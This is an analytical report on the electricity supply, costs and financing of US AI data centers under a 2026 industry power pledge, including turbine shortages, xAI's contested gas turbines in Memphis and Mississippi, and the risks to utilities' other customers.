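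The type of power plant depends on how a company meets its promise to "build, bring, or buy" power. A company that builds on its own site needs electricity day and night, and nearly always chooses natural gas. A company that stays on the grid can buy the output of a distant solar farm, because the pledge doesn't require the farm to generate power at the same time the data center uses it. At night, the grid supplies that data center from whatever plants are running, often gas or coal.

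### How the sources compare

The table's construction times for gas come from *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026), a release from the energy data company Enverus. The other times are approximate.

| Source | Time until it can run | Output | New supply under the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines, smaller turbines, fuel cells | 18–24 months | Steady | Yes |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | Up to 80 months | Steady | Yes |
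| Solar or wind with batteries | One to three years, plus any wait for a grid connection | Depends on weather; batteries usually cover a few hours | Yes |
| Reopened nuclear reactor | A few years | Steady | Yes |
| New small reactor | About 2030 or later | Steady | Yes |
| Nuclear reactor already running | None | Steady | Usually not |
| Old coal plant | None | Steady | Only if it would have closed |

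A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same fuel. Suppose the plant needs 7 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour and a small turbine needs 10 million. With gas at $4 per million Btu, a 100-megawatt data center running all year would pay about $10.5 million more for fuel if it used the small turbine. That is only about 1% of the data center's potential revenue, but the small turbine would also emit about 43% more carbon dioxide.

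Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Those from Bloom Energy, the leading manufacturer, emit roughly 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, according to Thomas. They still release carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. In mid-2026, Bloom could make only about 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year, though it planned to double that by the end of the year.

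Solar power is quick to build, but a data center running on it alone would need large batteries to get through the night. A 100-megawatt data center would need 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage for a 14-hour winter night, about twice the 678 megawatt-hours planned for a Meta data center in Bowling Green, Ohio. This is partly why developers of on-site plants usually pair batteries with gas. Another reason is that the power demand of AI training can rise and fall faster than an engine or turbine can follow.

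The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 also made solar less attractive by ending the federal credits for most solar and wind farms that start construction after July 4, 2026. Haubert's firm estimates that solar contract prices would have to rise 49% on average to make up for losing the investment credit. A contract priced at $40 per megawatt-hour would then cost about $60.

Old coal plants need no construction. Some utilities have delayed closing theirs and are also investing in gas, according to Argus Media's *Big Tech to sign pledge to pay for AI buildout* (2026). A coal plant emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide per kWh as an efficient gas plant, so keeping a coal plant open can cancel out the climate benefit of a company's solar contracts.

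### Waiting times and prices for turbines

Gas is the usual choice, but the most efficient turbines are hard to get. GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations at the end of June 2026, up from 100 three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of GE Vernova's two main rivals at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. These orders come from customers around the world, many of them utilities with no connection to data centers.

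GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the same quarter. At that pace, its backlog would take almost 10 years to clear, so delivery in 2031 depends on much higher production. S&P Global reported that by the spring Siemens Energy had sold out until its 2028 fiscal year, and that its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

Wood Mackenzie expects turbine prices to reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027, 195% more than in 2019, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. The turbines for a 500-megawatt plant would then cost $300 million, up from about $100 million in 2019. But some estimates for a whole combined-cycle plant have reached $3,000 per kilowatt. At that price, the turbines would be about a fifth of the total, and labor and other equipment would make up more of it.

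Foley, another Enverus analyst, estimates that an efficient new plant needs a contract at about $70 per megawatt-hour in Texas, or a capacity price above $400 per megawatt-day in PJM. PJM's latest auction paid $325. A developer there has little reason to build on auction revenue alone, but a long contract with a technology company could make the plant worthwhile. This is a good argument for the pledge's supply commitment, provided the companies sign contracts for new plants.

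Developers have turned to unusual equipment because of the shortage. Thomas found only one on-site project that planned to use the largest type of turbine. Other developers have ordered hundreds of small engines, or turbines built around old Boeing 747 engines. Crusoe, which develops data centers for OpenAI and others, agreed to pay $1.25 billion for 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. That is about $1,030 per kilowatt, and Boom doesn't expect to deliver the first turbines until 2027.

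### An on-site plant or a grid connection

On-site power is usually faster to get than a grid connection. In the busiest part of Virginia, a data center can wait up to seven years to connect to the grid. One developer there, Vantage, installed eight gas turbines and has run its data center on them since September 2025. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, a newsletter from Thomas's company, Cleanview, reports that people living a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines.

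The grid is usually more reliable than on-site power for the same money, because hundreds of plants can make up for one that fails. A data center with no grid connection needs its own spare generators. Haubert estimates that its total generating capacity must be about 1.1 times its demand if it uses engines or fuel cells and 1.5 times if it uses large turbines. A 300-megawatt data center would therefore need about 330 megawatts of engines or 450 megawatts of large turbines.

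Companies can accept a higher risk of outages when training an AI model than when answering customers' requests, because training can resume from a saved copy. Many companies therefore plan to start with their own power plants and connect to the grid later. In El Paso, Meta plans to run a data center on 813 small gas generators for its first five years, after which the local utility may connect the generators to its network. At OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, the turbines can become backup power once the grid connection is large enough. That would help with the pledge's backup commitment and could replace diesel generators.

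Harvard's Ari Peskoe told Inside Climate News that companies with their own power plants generally still need an agreement with a utility, particularly for times when those plants aren't working. A data center that uses the grid only when its own plant breaks down still needs grid capacity to be available.

A company with an on-site plant must also get its own air permit, often in a place where people already oppose the data center. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. Seven of the nine batches of computing power it promised Microsoft depend on that plant. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. The developers had already replaced their planned turbines with fuel cells, partly because of local opposition, but the fuel cells also need gas.

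A 2025 Ohio law made approval of on-site plants much easier. According to Thomas, they get a decision within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. This helps companies build supply quickly, as the pledge calls for, but neighbors may learn about a plant too late to object.

### Announced plants and working ones

Thomas identified 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a total capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Only about 2% of that capacity was operating in mid-2026.

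| Status of the on-site plant | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

xAI's two sites account for 1,498 megawatts of the operating capacity, Abilene for 360 and Vantage's Virginia site for 132. Thomas expected the total to reach about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 by the end of 2027.

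Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives a higher figure for construction. The research firm BloombergNEF counted about 7.5 gigawatts of on-site gas power under construction in March, out of 114 gigawatts planned worldwide. The difference may come from what each firm counts, as Thomas also gives a total of 7.8 gigawatts that includes projects where builders have started on the data center, even if no power equipment is visible yet.

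Some announced projects may never be built. Fermi America describes its 17-gigawatt Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. The company had no tenant, and without one it couldn't raise the money to build.

Nearly all of the on-site equipment runs on gas. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the capacity that companies have installed or have permits for, and all five sell gas engines, gas turbines or fuel cells. Haubert forecasts that through 2030, gas will supply 29.6 of the 31.6 gigawatts of on-site capacity at new data centers and factories. This forecast is about a third of the capacity Thomas found in announcements, which suggests that most of the announced plants will open after 2030 or not at all.

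The grid will remain data centers' main source of power. Haubert forecasts that it will serve about 64% of new data center capacity between 2026 and 2030, and on-site plants the other 36%. S&P Global (2026) expects data centers in Texas alone to draw 13.5 gigawatts from the grid in 2026, almost seven times the on-site capacity operating nationwide. Nobody can trace grid electricity to particular plants, but gas is the largest source of US power, so it supplies many grid-connected data centers too.

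The pledge's original signers account for much of the recent growth in on-site power. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts in 2026, including 2.7 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). SemiAnalysis also reports that Google, which had long avoided on-site gas, will use 930 megawatts of turbines in Texas and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming. Thomas, however, notes that Google has confirmed its partnership with the Texas plant's developer but has not publicly committed to buying the plant's output.

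### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI owns about three-quarters of the on-site power operating at US data centers, and its plants show how a company can supply its own electricity and still impose costs on its neighbors. It brought mobile gas generators to its Colossus data center in Memphis in June 2024 and had the first computers running by early September. Residents of South Memphis protested that xAI was running turbines without permits and polluting their community. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines.

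For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights group NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued on April 14, 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, installed turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that by April there were at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

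The dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a stationary source of pollution under the Clean Air Act. The Act generally requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large stationary source, and the permit can require equipment that reduces emissions. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines would be exempt. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Any of the 27 turbines still in place would pass that limit between August and December 2026.

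On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's clean air plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She accepted that the regulator had told xAI the opposite but said the court didn't have to follow the regulator's view. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, though her ruling removes one of its main defenses. xAI may still argue that it should face a lower penalty because it relied on the regulator.

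In June the Trump administration's Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and dismiss it, arguing that the NAACP couldn't continue over the government's objection (Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Brown refused on October 19. Jones (2026) notes in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* that a ruling for the government could have limited private lawsuits under other environmental laws too.

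The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI separately asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying the military relies on the company's AI model, Grok, for targeting.

The NAACP says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an alleged total of more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. (SpaceX now owns xAI.) The two figures may cover different numbers of turbines, and both are allegations rather than measurements.

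The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and fine xAI up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The maximum fine would be about $45 million a year for a single violation, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately. Thomas estimates that 495 megawatts of computing could bring in about $5 billion a year, so even the higher fine might not have stopped a company from starting early. An order to install controls could matter more than a fine to the people living nearby.

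### The promised 1.2 gigawatts and batteries

The xAI turbines that Thomas counted in mid-2026 have a combined rated capacity of almost 1.5 gigawatts, more than the 1.2 gigawatts that Gwynne Shotwell promised in March as the main power source for the company's supercomputer. Satellite images showed foundations for many more turbines.

But that total covers two data centers, and many of the turbines are temporary. A promised main power source should presumably be able to run for years, and xAI's right to run the Southaven turbines is in dispute. xAI had also installed much of its equipment before March, so not all of the 1.5 gigawatts resulted from the pledge.

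The promise of enough batteries to back up Memphis is harder to check. Tesla has sold xAI about $430 million of its large Megapack batteries. xAI had installed 324 megawatts by May 2025. Thomas estimates that it is aiming for about 1,000 megawatts but gives no later count.

Shotwell didn't say how long the batteries could supply the city. If they can run for two hours at full output, like those planned in Bowling Green, they could help in a short emergency but not through a long storm. They would also have to be charged when the emergency began, and xAI needs some of that stored energy to keep its own computers running.

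### The companies' clean power deals

The technology companies' defenders reply that the companies are still the largest corporate buyers of clean power. Rich Powell, chief executive of the Clean Energy Buyers Association, says its members, who include the large technology companies, signed most of the record corporate deals of 2024 and 2025. Biz New Orleans credits Amazon with more than 700 projects totaling over 40 gigawatts, and Google with more than 22 gigawatts added over the past decade.

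Corporate buyers have contracts for at least 65.6 gigawatts of operating clean capacity, compared with about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas at data centers. Even if the clean plants averaged only a quarter of their maximum output, they would generate about 16 gigawatts, eight times the gas plants' maximum. These figures are strong evidence of what the companies have already done, but many of the contracts are years old, so they don't show which plants will supply the next data centers.

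The companies have also signed a number of nuclear deals, which differ in how much supply they add.

| Company | Nuclear deal | Adds supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Power from the reopening Three Mile Island plant | Yes |
| Google | Help to reopen the Duane Arnold plant | Yes |
| Amazon | Data center next to the running Susquehanna plant | No |
| Amazon | Small reactors of up to 960 megawatts | Yes, if built |
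| Meta | 2.1 gigawatts from Vistra's existing plants | No |
| Meta | 1.2-gigawatt campus from the developer Oklo | Yes, possibly around 2030 |

The Susquehanna and Vistra deals can lower the buyer's reported emissions without lowering the country's, because gas plants may replace the nuclear power that other customers lose.

Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio shows how the first power plants a company builds can differ from its long-term plans. Meta has announced nuclear deals with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower for the campus, but the plants under construction there in 2026 were two 200-megawatt gas plants with no grid connection. These may run less once new reactors open, though Meta will have little reason to close them early if it still needs more power.

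### Whether the pledge will speed up gas

Environmental groups fear the pledge will lead to more gas plants because it asks for new supply without limiting emissions. Jackson Morris of NRDC called bringing new power "part of the right answer" but said that this alone does nothing to prevent more pollution. Latitude Media reported that the Sierra Club responded to the signing by citing its own tracker, which shows enough planned gas plants to increase current capacity by nearly 50%.

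That count can't show an effect of the pledge, because developers had planned those plants before anyone signed it. It also includes gas plants for all customers, not just data centers, and many may never open. The United States has roughly 500 gigawatts of gas plants, so the count implies almost 250 more, while Wood Mackenzie expects 63 gigawatts of additions through 2030.

The timing of on-site projects also suggests that the pledge had little effect. Developers announced nearly 57 gigawatts of on-site power in 2025, or about 4.7 a month, and another 26 gigawatts in the first five months of 2026, or 5.2 a month. Some of the 2026 announcements came before the March pledge. On-site power also didn't become a larger share of developers' plans. An earlier Cleanview analysis put it at 30% of planned data center capacity, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*.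 Thomas's mid-2026 update put it at more than 25%.

Long waits for grid connections explain the growth better. They gave companies a reason to build their own plants well before the pledge, and the on-site plants that are quickest to build run on gas. The loss of tax credits makes solar and wind more expensive whether or not a company signed. Permitting policy also matters. States such as Ohio speed up on-site gas plants, and the Justice Department has tried to stop a lawsuit over xAI's. Trump's promise of fast federal permits could add to this, but it doesn't remove obstacles such as the New Jersey air permit that Nebius is waiting for.

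The pledge could still encourage gas by supporting separate electricity rates. Thomas attributes the growth of on-site power in Ohio partly to AEP Ohio's tariff for data centers. A company that would have to pay for unused grid power may prefer to build its own gas plant. The terms that protect households from stranded costs can therefore increase pollution near data centers, unless states also require cleaner equipment or make it easier to connect solar farms and batteries.

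## What the pledge costs the companies and what investors expect

Building a new gas plant and grid connection for a large AI data center would add roughly 8% to the project's cost. The companies can afford that, so cost alone is a poor excuse for breaking the pledge. Households face a bigger financial risk from the rest of the companies' spending, which is growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in.

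### A gigawatt of computing and a gigawatt of gas

In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated that a 1-gigawatt AI data center costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on its chips, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (*伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本*, 2026). The higher figure, for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, consists of $26.8 billion for computing racks and $12.7 billion for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

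Such estimates change quickly. 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that Bernstein's June figure for the same systems was about $47 billion. The firm has since lowered its assumptions about memory prices and storage.

The average combined-cycle gas plant cost $2,157 per kilowatt to build in 2025, up 66% in two years, according to *Cost to Build a Natural Gas-Fired Power Plant Surges 66%, BNEF Says* (Saul, 2026). The investment bank Lazard's annual *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026) gives a range of $1,450 to $2,100, but adds that developers of early-stage projects are getting quotes of $2,400 to $2,600. IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026) puts the newest proposals at $2,500 or more. IEEFA opposes most new gas plants, but its figure matches Lazard's quotes. At $2,500 per kilowatt, a 1-gigawatt plant costs $2.5 billion.

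Lazard's figures leave out the grid connection, network upgrades and pipelines to the plant. Grid work has no standard price because its cost depends on distance and on how much spare capacity nearby lines have. The calculation below therefore uses the $80 million substation and $600 million transmission line from the earlier example of a data center under the pledge.

| Case | Data center | Gas plant | Grid work | Power as a share of data center cost |
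|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plant, substation only | $39.5 billion | $1.45 billion | $0.08 billion | 3.9% |
| Plant at $2,500 per kilowatt | $39.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.68 billion | 8.1% |
| Same, with enough plant for PJM to count 1 gigawatt | $39.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.68 billion | 9.8% |
| Cheaper data center, plant at $3,000 per kilowatt | $34.6 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.68 billion | 10.6% |

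PJM credits a combined-cycle plant with 78% of its maximum output, according to Lazard. A company would need about 1,280 megawatts of gas plants to add 1,000 megawatts to PJM's supply, so the cost is higher in the third case.

Other estimates of the data center's cost don't change the result much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which would make the second case's power costs 10.6% of the total. Nvidia told investors in August that it could sell about $40 billion of its own equipment per gigawatt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026). With Bernstein's $12.7 billion added for everything else, power's share would fall to 6%. An expensive transmission line could matter more. If the grid work cost $2 billion instead of $680 million, the share in the second case would be about 11%.

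### Buying the power under contract

A company that signs a long-term contract doesn't pay for the plant up front, so it is fairer to compare yearly costs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a data center with 1 gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. On its assumptions, the data center uses about 7.1 billion kWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kWh, that electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the total.

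Lazard estimates that power from a new combined-cycle plant costs $51 to $129 per megawatt-hour, averaging $90. At the average, a contract for all of the data center's electricity would cost about $640 million a year, or 7.5% of a slightly higher total cost. If delivery over the grid added $20 per megawatt-hour, the share would be 9%. Power therefore makes up a similar share of the cost whether the company builds the plant or buys power from it.

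Building the plant and contracting for its power appear differently in the company's accounts. If the company builds the plant, it records $2.5 billion as capital spending during construction. If it signs a 15-year contract, a developer raises the $2.5 billion, and the company records about $640 million a year as an operating expense once the plant delivers power. The contract still commits the company to pay $9.6 billion, which does not appear in its capital spending. That total is higher than the construction cost because it also covers fuel, maintenance and the developer's profit.

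A company with cheap financing may save money by owning the plant. Lazard's average price falls from $90 to $78 if the owner pays 6% instead of 8% on its debt and 8% instead of 12% to its shareholders. That would save this data center about $85 million a year. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, reports that hyperscalers are moving from buying power to owning it, and cites Alphabet's $4.75 billion purchase of Intersect Power.

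The pledge costs less than these totals, because the companies would have bought electricity anyway. Rabobank puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for power from the grid. Switching from the grid to an on-site plant would cost the data center between $35 million and $530 million more a year. Even the higher figure is about 6% of its yearly cost. A company that wanted its own plant so it could open sooner would have paid the extra cost without the pledge.

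### The 2026 spending plans

The companies have raised their capital spending plans by far more than the power plants would cost. The table's figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of spending by the four largest hyperscalers. The count leaves out Oracle, whose financial year ends in May.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
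|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Bernstein expects companies to add about 18 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States in 2026. At $3.18 billion per gigawatt, new gas plants and grid work for all of that capacity would cost about $57 billion, or roughly 8% of the four companies' spending plans. That is less than the roughly $90 billion they have added to those plans since January.

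The comparison is rough because the four companies also build abroad, other companies will own some of the 18 gigawatts, and manufacturers would need years to deliver that many turbines. But it suggests that equipment and time limit the supply of new power more than money does.

Part of the companies' future spending on power also falls outside these plans. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), published by 金融界, another Chinese financial site, reports that by the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's was more than $800 billion. These totals combine energy contracts with leases, construction and equipment, so they don't show how much the companies have committed to electricity alone.

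### What analysts expected in March

Dan Ives, who leads technology research at the investment firm Wedbush, was one of the few analysts to describe the pledge as a real burden. He said it removed a "major headache" for the Trump administration before the midterm elections but "creates a significant bottleneck with big tech organizations," according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Gather At White House* (2026).

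The bottleneck is more plausibly time than money. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt data center would lose more than $5 billion, twice the price of its gas plant.

Ben Heininger of the consulting firm Baringa also expected the work to be difficult. He told Argus Media that technology companies would have to behave like vertically integrated utilities, which plan power plants and transmission lines together. A company that paid for a plant but not enough transmission could expose customers to higher prices, because the new power might not reach them.

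Moody's was already forecasting $3 trillion of data center investment by 2030, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Big Tech Firms Commit to Power AI Growth*. Bisnow cited a McKinsey estimate of $7 trillion worldwide for building and powering data centers over the same period. Neither figure is an estimate of the spending the pledge would add.

Share prices from those weeks are a poor measure of what investors thought of the pledge. Trump announced it on February 24, and the next day Nvidia reported that its quarterly profit had risen 94% from a year earlier, to about $43 billion. That news could easily have moved technology and power stocks more than a voluntary pledge about electricity did.

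Investors reacted more clearly to the companies' overall spending. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Amazon's shares fell in late October because its AI spending overshadowed growth in its cloud business. If power is about 8% of a data center's cost, shareholders have more reason to worry about the cost of chips than the cost of power.

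### Who gains from new power supply

Turbine makers had the clearest prospects. GE Vernova's turbine backlog grew 16% between the end of March and the end of June, so demand rose after the signing. The company will not receive most of the revenue from those orders for years.

Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* reports that the electrical equipment makers ABB and Eaton, like GE Vernova, are receiving orders faster than they can fill them, and that large transformers cost about 80% more than five years ago. Groww is a stockbroker, so it has an interest in making these companies sound attractive, but the long waits for transformers support its account.

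Bloom Energy and gas engine makers had large orders before the pledge. According to Power Magazine, Oracle agreed in July 2025 to use fuel cells from Bloom, which promised to deliver enough to power an entire data center within 90 days. In October 2025 Oracle ordered 2.3 gigawatts of gas generation from VoltaGrid, a Houston company that uses Jenbacher engines.

The pledge could both help and hurt independent power producers. Lazard estimates that an existing combined-cycle plant costs an average of $42 per megawatt-hour to run, while power from a new one costs $90. The owner of an existing plant could sell to a data center for $70 and earn $28 per megawatt-hour, and the data center would pay less than for new supply. But such a contract wouldn't normally count as "new or otherwise additive" power. If the companies add enough supply, market prices will fall and owners of existing plants will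 earn less. These owners therefore do best if demand grows and the companies are slow to add the power they promised.

In *White House’s “BYOG” policy creates opportunities*, the law firm McDermott sees an opening for power producers that build plants, and predicts joint ventures between producers and data center developers. The firm presumably has an interest in advising on those deals, but its reasoning is sensible because few technology companies have experience running power plants.

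When they reported results for the end of 2025, before the signing, the utilities FirstEnergy, Public Service Enterprise Group, Duke Energy, Southern Company, DTE Energy and AEP significantly increased their five-year spending plans, according to S&P Global. Many also raised or extended their profit growth forecasts. The pledge could reduce those profits if data centers pay for equipment up front.

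Chipmakers stand to gain far more than any of these companies. Nvidia's figure of $40 billion in equipment per gigawatt is 16 times the cost of the gas plant, so it has a reason to help customers find power. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia secured 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI at a campus in Portsmouth. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that capacity could hold about $170 billion of Nvidia's equipment.

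### A bill too small to change behavior

If electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, charging the companies for it may not affect how much they use. Rabobank puts power at 10% to 15% of the total cost, higher than Epoch AI's 7%. Bernstein calculates that electricity for a 1-gigawatt data center would cost about $1.3 billion a year, even at a high price of 15 cents per kWh. The $39.5 billion construction cost, spread over six years, is $6.6 billion a year.

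If the price of electricity doubled, the cost of running Epoch AI's data center would rise by 7%, and its owner would probably keep every server on. The energy part of a household's bill would double if the household used the same amount of electricity. The companies can therefore outbid other customers for scarce power, turbines and transformers without much effect on their own business.

This is a good reason to doubt that prices alone will make data centers use less power in a shortage. The payments still matter, because without them a utility with 1 million customers would have to collect $3,180 from each to cover the $3.18 billion for a plant and grid work. That amount is small for a company that plans to spend $200 billion in a year.

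### Spending the companies had already planned

Much of the spending on power would have happened without the pledge. Power Magazine attributes Oracle's on-site plants largely to waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in Texas.

The increase in capital spending plans since January isn't good evidence that the pledge had an effect either. Companies don't report their spending on power plants separately, and rising memory prices or orders for more chips could explain the increase. Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its plan in October was unrelated to the pledge. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft made the cut because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity.

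For a company that already had take-or-pay contracts and its own generation, the extra cost of keeping the pledge could be close to zero.

### Debt and unpaid costs

Whether the companies can pay for their power matters more to households than how much it costs, because a long contract protects other customers only while the company can honor it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow, use savings or find other financing to cover the difference.

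Moody's found that these five companies had committed about $662 billion to data center leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on their balance sheets, according to Fortune (2026). Developers often rely on such leases to borrow money for construction, so their lenders and the local utility can both depend on the same tenant.

Oracle already showed signs of strain in March. Power Magazine cites Bloomberg reports that the company planned to cut thousands of jobs under pressure from its AI spending, and that it and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts. Financing problems and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts were among the reasons. Meta was in talks to lease the expansion site, and Nvidia was paying the developer a $150 million deposit.

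Abilene suggests that a site with power can find another tenant while demand is strong. This would be harder in a general downturn, when many companies would be trying to leave at once. Plans can also change quickly. Klaus and MacCarthy cite Wood Mackenzie data showing that announcements of new data centers fell by half between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

The servers also wear out long before the power plant does. Bernstein spreads the cost of a data center over six years, while Lazard expects a gas plant to last 30. Replacing the computing racks every six years would require four more purchases during the plant's life, each costing $27 billion at today's price. At any of those points, the owner could decide that the data center is no longer worth keeping.

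Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was much more optimistic in August, saying he had heard that investments in AI data centers now paid for themselves in less than a year. If that is true, the debt is safe, but Nvidia sells the equipment and Huang was repeating someone else's figure.

A utility's contract may be with a financially weaker subsidiary rather than the technology company itself. Earthjustice told Argus Media it was unclear whether the pledge covers subsidiaries and special-purpose companies, which often sign the contracts with utilities. For example, a subsidiary might agree to repay $3.18 billion for a plant and grid work in equal parts over 15 years, then close after six years, having paid about $1.3 billion, ignoring interest. If the utility held $500 million in collateral, about $1.4 billion would remain unpaid. Unless the parent company guaranteed the contract, the utility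 might have no claim against it and could ask other customers to pay.
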